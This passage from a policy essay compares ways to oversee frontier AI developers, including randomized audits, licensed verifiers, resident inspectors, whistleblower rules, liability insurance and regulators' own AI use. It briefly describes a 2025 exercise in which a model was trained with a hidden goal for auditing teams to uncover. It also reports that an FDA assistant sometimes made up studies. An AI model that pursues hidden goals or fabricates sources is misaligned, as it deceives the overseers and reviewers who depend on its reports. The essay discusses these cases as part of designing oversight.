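The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest ones improved most. Duflo and colleagues think factories cleaned up because they expected the board to receive accurate figures. The board did punish factories that went far over the limit. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

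The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a higher fee achieves little if nobody checks the work, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
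| Who chooses the checker | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer, from those with licences |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer |
| Who repeats the work | Nobody as a matter of routine | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings | Somebody, if the under secretary orders it |
| What happens to inaccurate checkers | They could lose their certificates | Their pay falls | They can lose their licences |

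The FRONTIER Act resembles the system that failed in that developers choose and pay their auditors. It forbids developers to make an annual auditor's pay depend on the result, and it tells the under secretary to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest. But a fixed fee doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. Congress could fix this fairly easily by having the under secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a fund that developers pay into.

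The repeat visits would be harder to copy. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number, whereas two competent verifiers might honestly disagree about whether OpenAI's risk monitoring is adequate. One solution is to give the verifier a problem whose answer somebody already knows. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal like this, where the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. A regulator could test verifiers the same way, though somebody would have to build the flawed models.

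### Inspectors on site and employees who speak up

Audits and safety cases rely mostly on what a company prepares for outsiders. A resident inspector, who works at the company every day, can see more of what its staff do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at each nuclear power station, where they read logs, walk around and attend meetings.

An inspector still has to understand what the staff are doing and decide what to ask. The nuclear commission had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor lid. In 2012 an American banking regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted information about the unit from its reports and that the examiners had been slow to notice. Inspectors may also come to see their hosts as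 colleagues, so the nuclear commission moves them after a few years. An AI agency could find that difficult because it would have few suitable people to rotate.

Employees already have the knowledge that an inspector has to acquire. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud may differ in other ways, but this is good evidence that rewards matter as well as protection.

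AI laws have concentrated on protecting whistleblowers. The Illinois law creates confidential channels for employees who report safety concerns and protects them from retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The draft Great American AI Act would have given employees who suffered retaliation their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such protections. The bill would let anyone report a serious incident to the government in confidence, but confidentiality would do little to protect an engineer who is one of six people with access to a secret model.

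Whistleblower rules require little from the government, since the employee supplies the information and much of the expertise. They fail if staff think that speaking up will harm a company whose shares they own. More importantly, they fail if nobody inside the company sees the problem, as when a developer doesn't know what its own AI agents are doing.

### Insurers as inspectors

Lawsuits alone are a weak deterrent against harm that would cost more than the developer owns. AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to private verifiers. Like a verifier, an insurer would assess the developer, but it would lose its own money if it was too lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a licensed verifier would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed.

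In the earlier invented example, a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and the developer refuses to spend $4 billion to halve that chance. If the law made the developer insure the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $10 billion without the safety work and $5 billion with it. The developer would save $5 billion on premiums by spending $4 billion, so it would do the work without an order from a regulator.

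This depends on two conditions that are both hard to meet. First, insurers must be able to cover the full harm. If they covered only $100 billion, the premium would fall by just $1 billion and the developer would still refuse the work. Second, insurers must be able to tell whether the work made the model safer, or they would charge careful and careless developers the same. Insurers set most premiums from past claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from, so they would have to hire the same scarce specialists as everyone else.

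The American system for insuring nuclear plants offers a partial solution. Each plant must have $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. The government doesn't have to predict which reactor will fail, and every operator has a reason to care how the others behave. A pool of AI developers could raise more money than any single insurer, but $16 billion would be far too little for the disasters that worry advocates of frontier AI regulation. The government would have to decide how much insurance to require, and a court would still have to establish that a particular model helped cause the harm.

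### Regulators that use AI themselves

A short-staffed agency might use AI to read safety cases, look for contradictions between reports or build tests. American agencies already use AI widely. Caputo cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses, 445 of which the agencies classed as high-impact, and points out that the government has been cutting its expert staff at the same time. The inventory does not show how well the AI works.

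Researchers have the clearest numbers on choosing where to send inspectors. Levine and his colleagues estimated that the federal workplace safety agency could have prevented about twice as many injuries if it had used machine learning to predict where they would happen. A 2018 study of American water pollution by Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks estimated that similar predictions could help inspectors find several times as many violations. Both studies used past records to calculate what better targeting would have achieved, so neither shows what happens when inspectors follow the predictions. These methods would also do little for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build it and a regulator doesn't need an algorithm to choose among them.

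Reading and checking documents is closer to what an AI regulator would need. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and the agency's leaders said it greatly shortened some tasks. But employees told CNN the following month that it sometimes made up studies. Reviewers could approve a drug based on a made-up study unless they check every reference, which may leave them with little time saved. Today's models are much better than those of 2025, but little published evidence shows how much they improve regulators' decisions.

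Caputo proposes that each agency keep a file on every AI system it uses, recording its purpose, tests and changes, and that courts give more weight to decisions by agencies that audited their tools properly. An agency that regulates frontier AI has an extra problem, because the best tools come from the companies it oversees. If officials used Claude to review Anthropic's safety case, the same flaw could affect both the model and the review. They could use a rival's model on government computers, but they would still need people who could tell whether an analysis was sound or only seemed plausible.

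### The least each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | The least technical capacity the public side needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval with safety cases | The developer | Agency reviewers, before release | Enough specialists to find the weak step in every case on time |
| Rules that the company writes | The developer | Officials or outside auditors, mostly afterwards | A few people who can recognise a vague promise or a broken one |
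| Licensed verifiers | The developer and the verifier | The agency, by repeating a sample of the work | Specialists who can tell a good verifier from a bad one |
| Resident inspectors | The inspectors | Their agency | Several experienced people for each developer |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Investigators | Somebody who can recognise a serious warning quickly |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Insurers, and victims after an accident | Courts | Experts who can trace the harm, and officials who can set the amount of cover |

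The costs could differ greatly. As a rough illustration, suppose there are seven very large developers, each releasing four models and receiving two verifier reports a year, and that a serious review takes six specialists three months.

- Approving every model would take 28 reviews, or 42 specialist-years.
- Repeating a fifth of the verifiers' work, as in Gujarat, would take about three reviews, or 4.5 specialist-years.

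A researcher who uses as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher would cost about $950,000 a year. At that rate, approval would cost about $40 million and the repeat checks about $4 million. CAISI's current budget of about $15 million would cover the repeat checks but not approval, while the $100 million a year in the draft Great American AI Act would cover both. The cheaper plan moves most of the work to verifiers, who would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, and it saves nothing if the agency can't tell when a verifier is wrong.

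If companies wrote their own rules, the government could manage with even fewer officials, but those officials would have to take more of what developers told them on trust. Even an office that only receives warnings needs someone who understands them and knows whom to tell, as Australia found when OpenAI emailed a warning about the Medicare portal to a public inbox.
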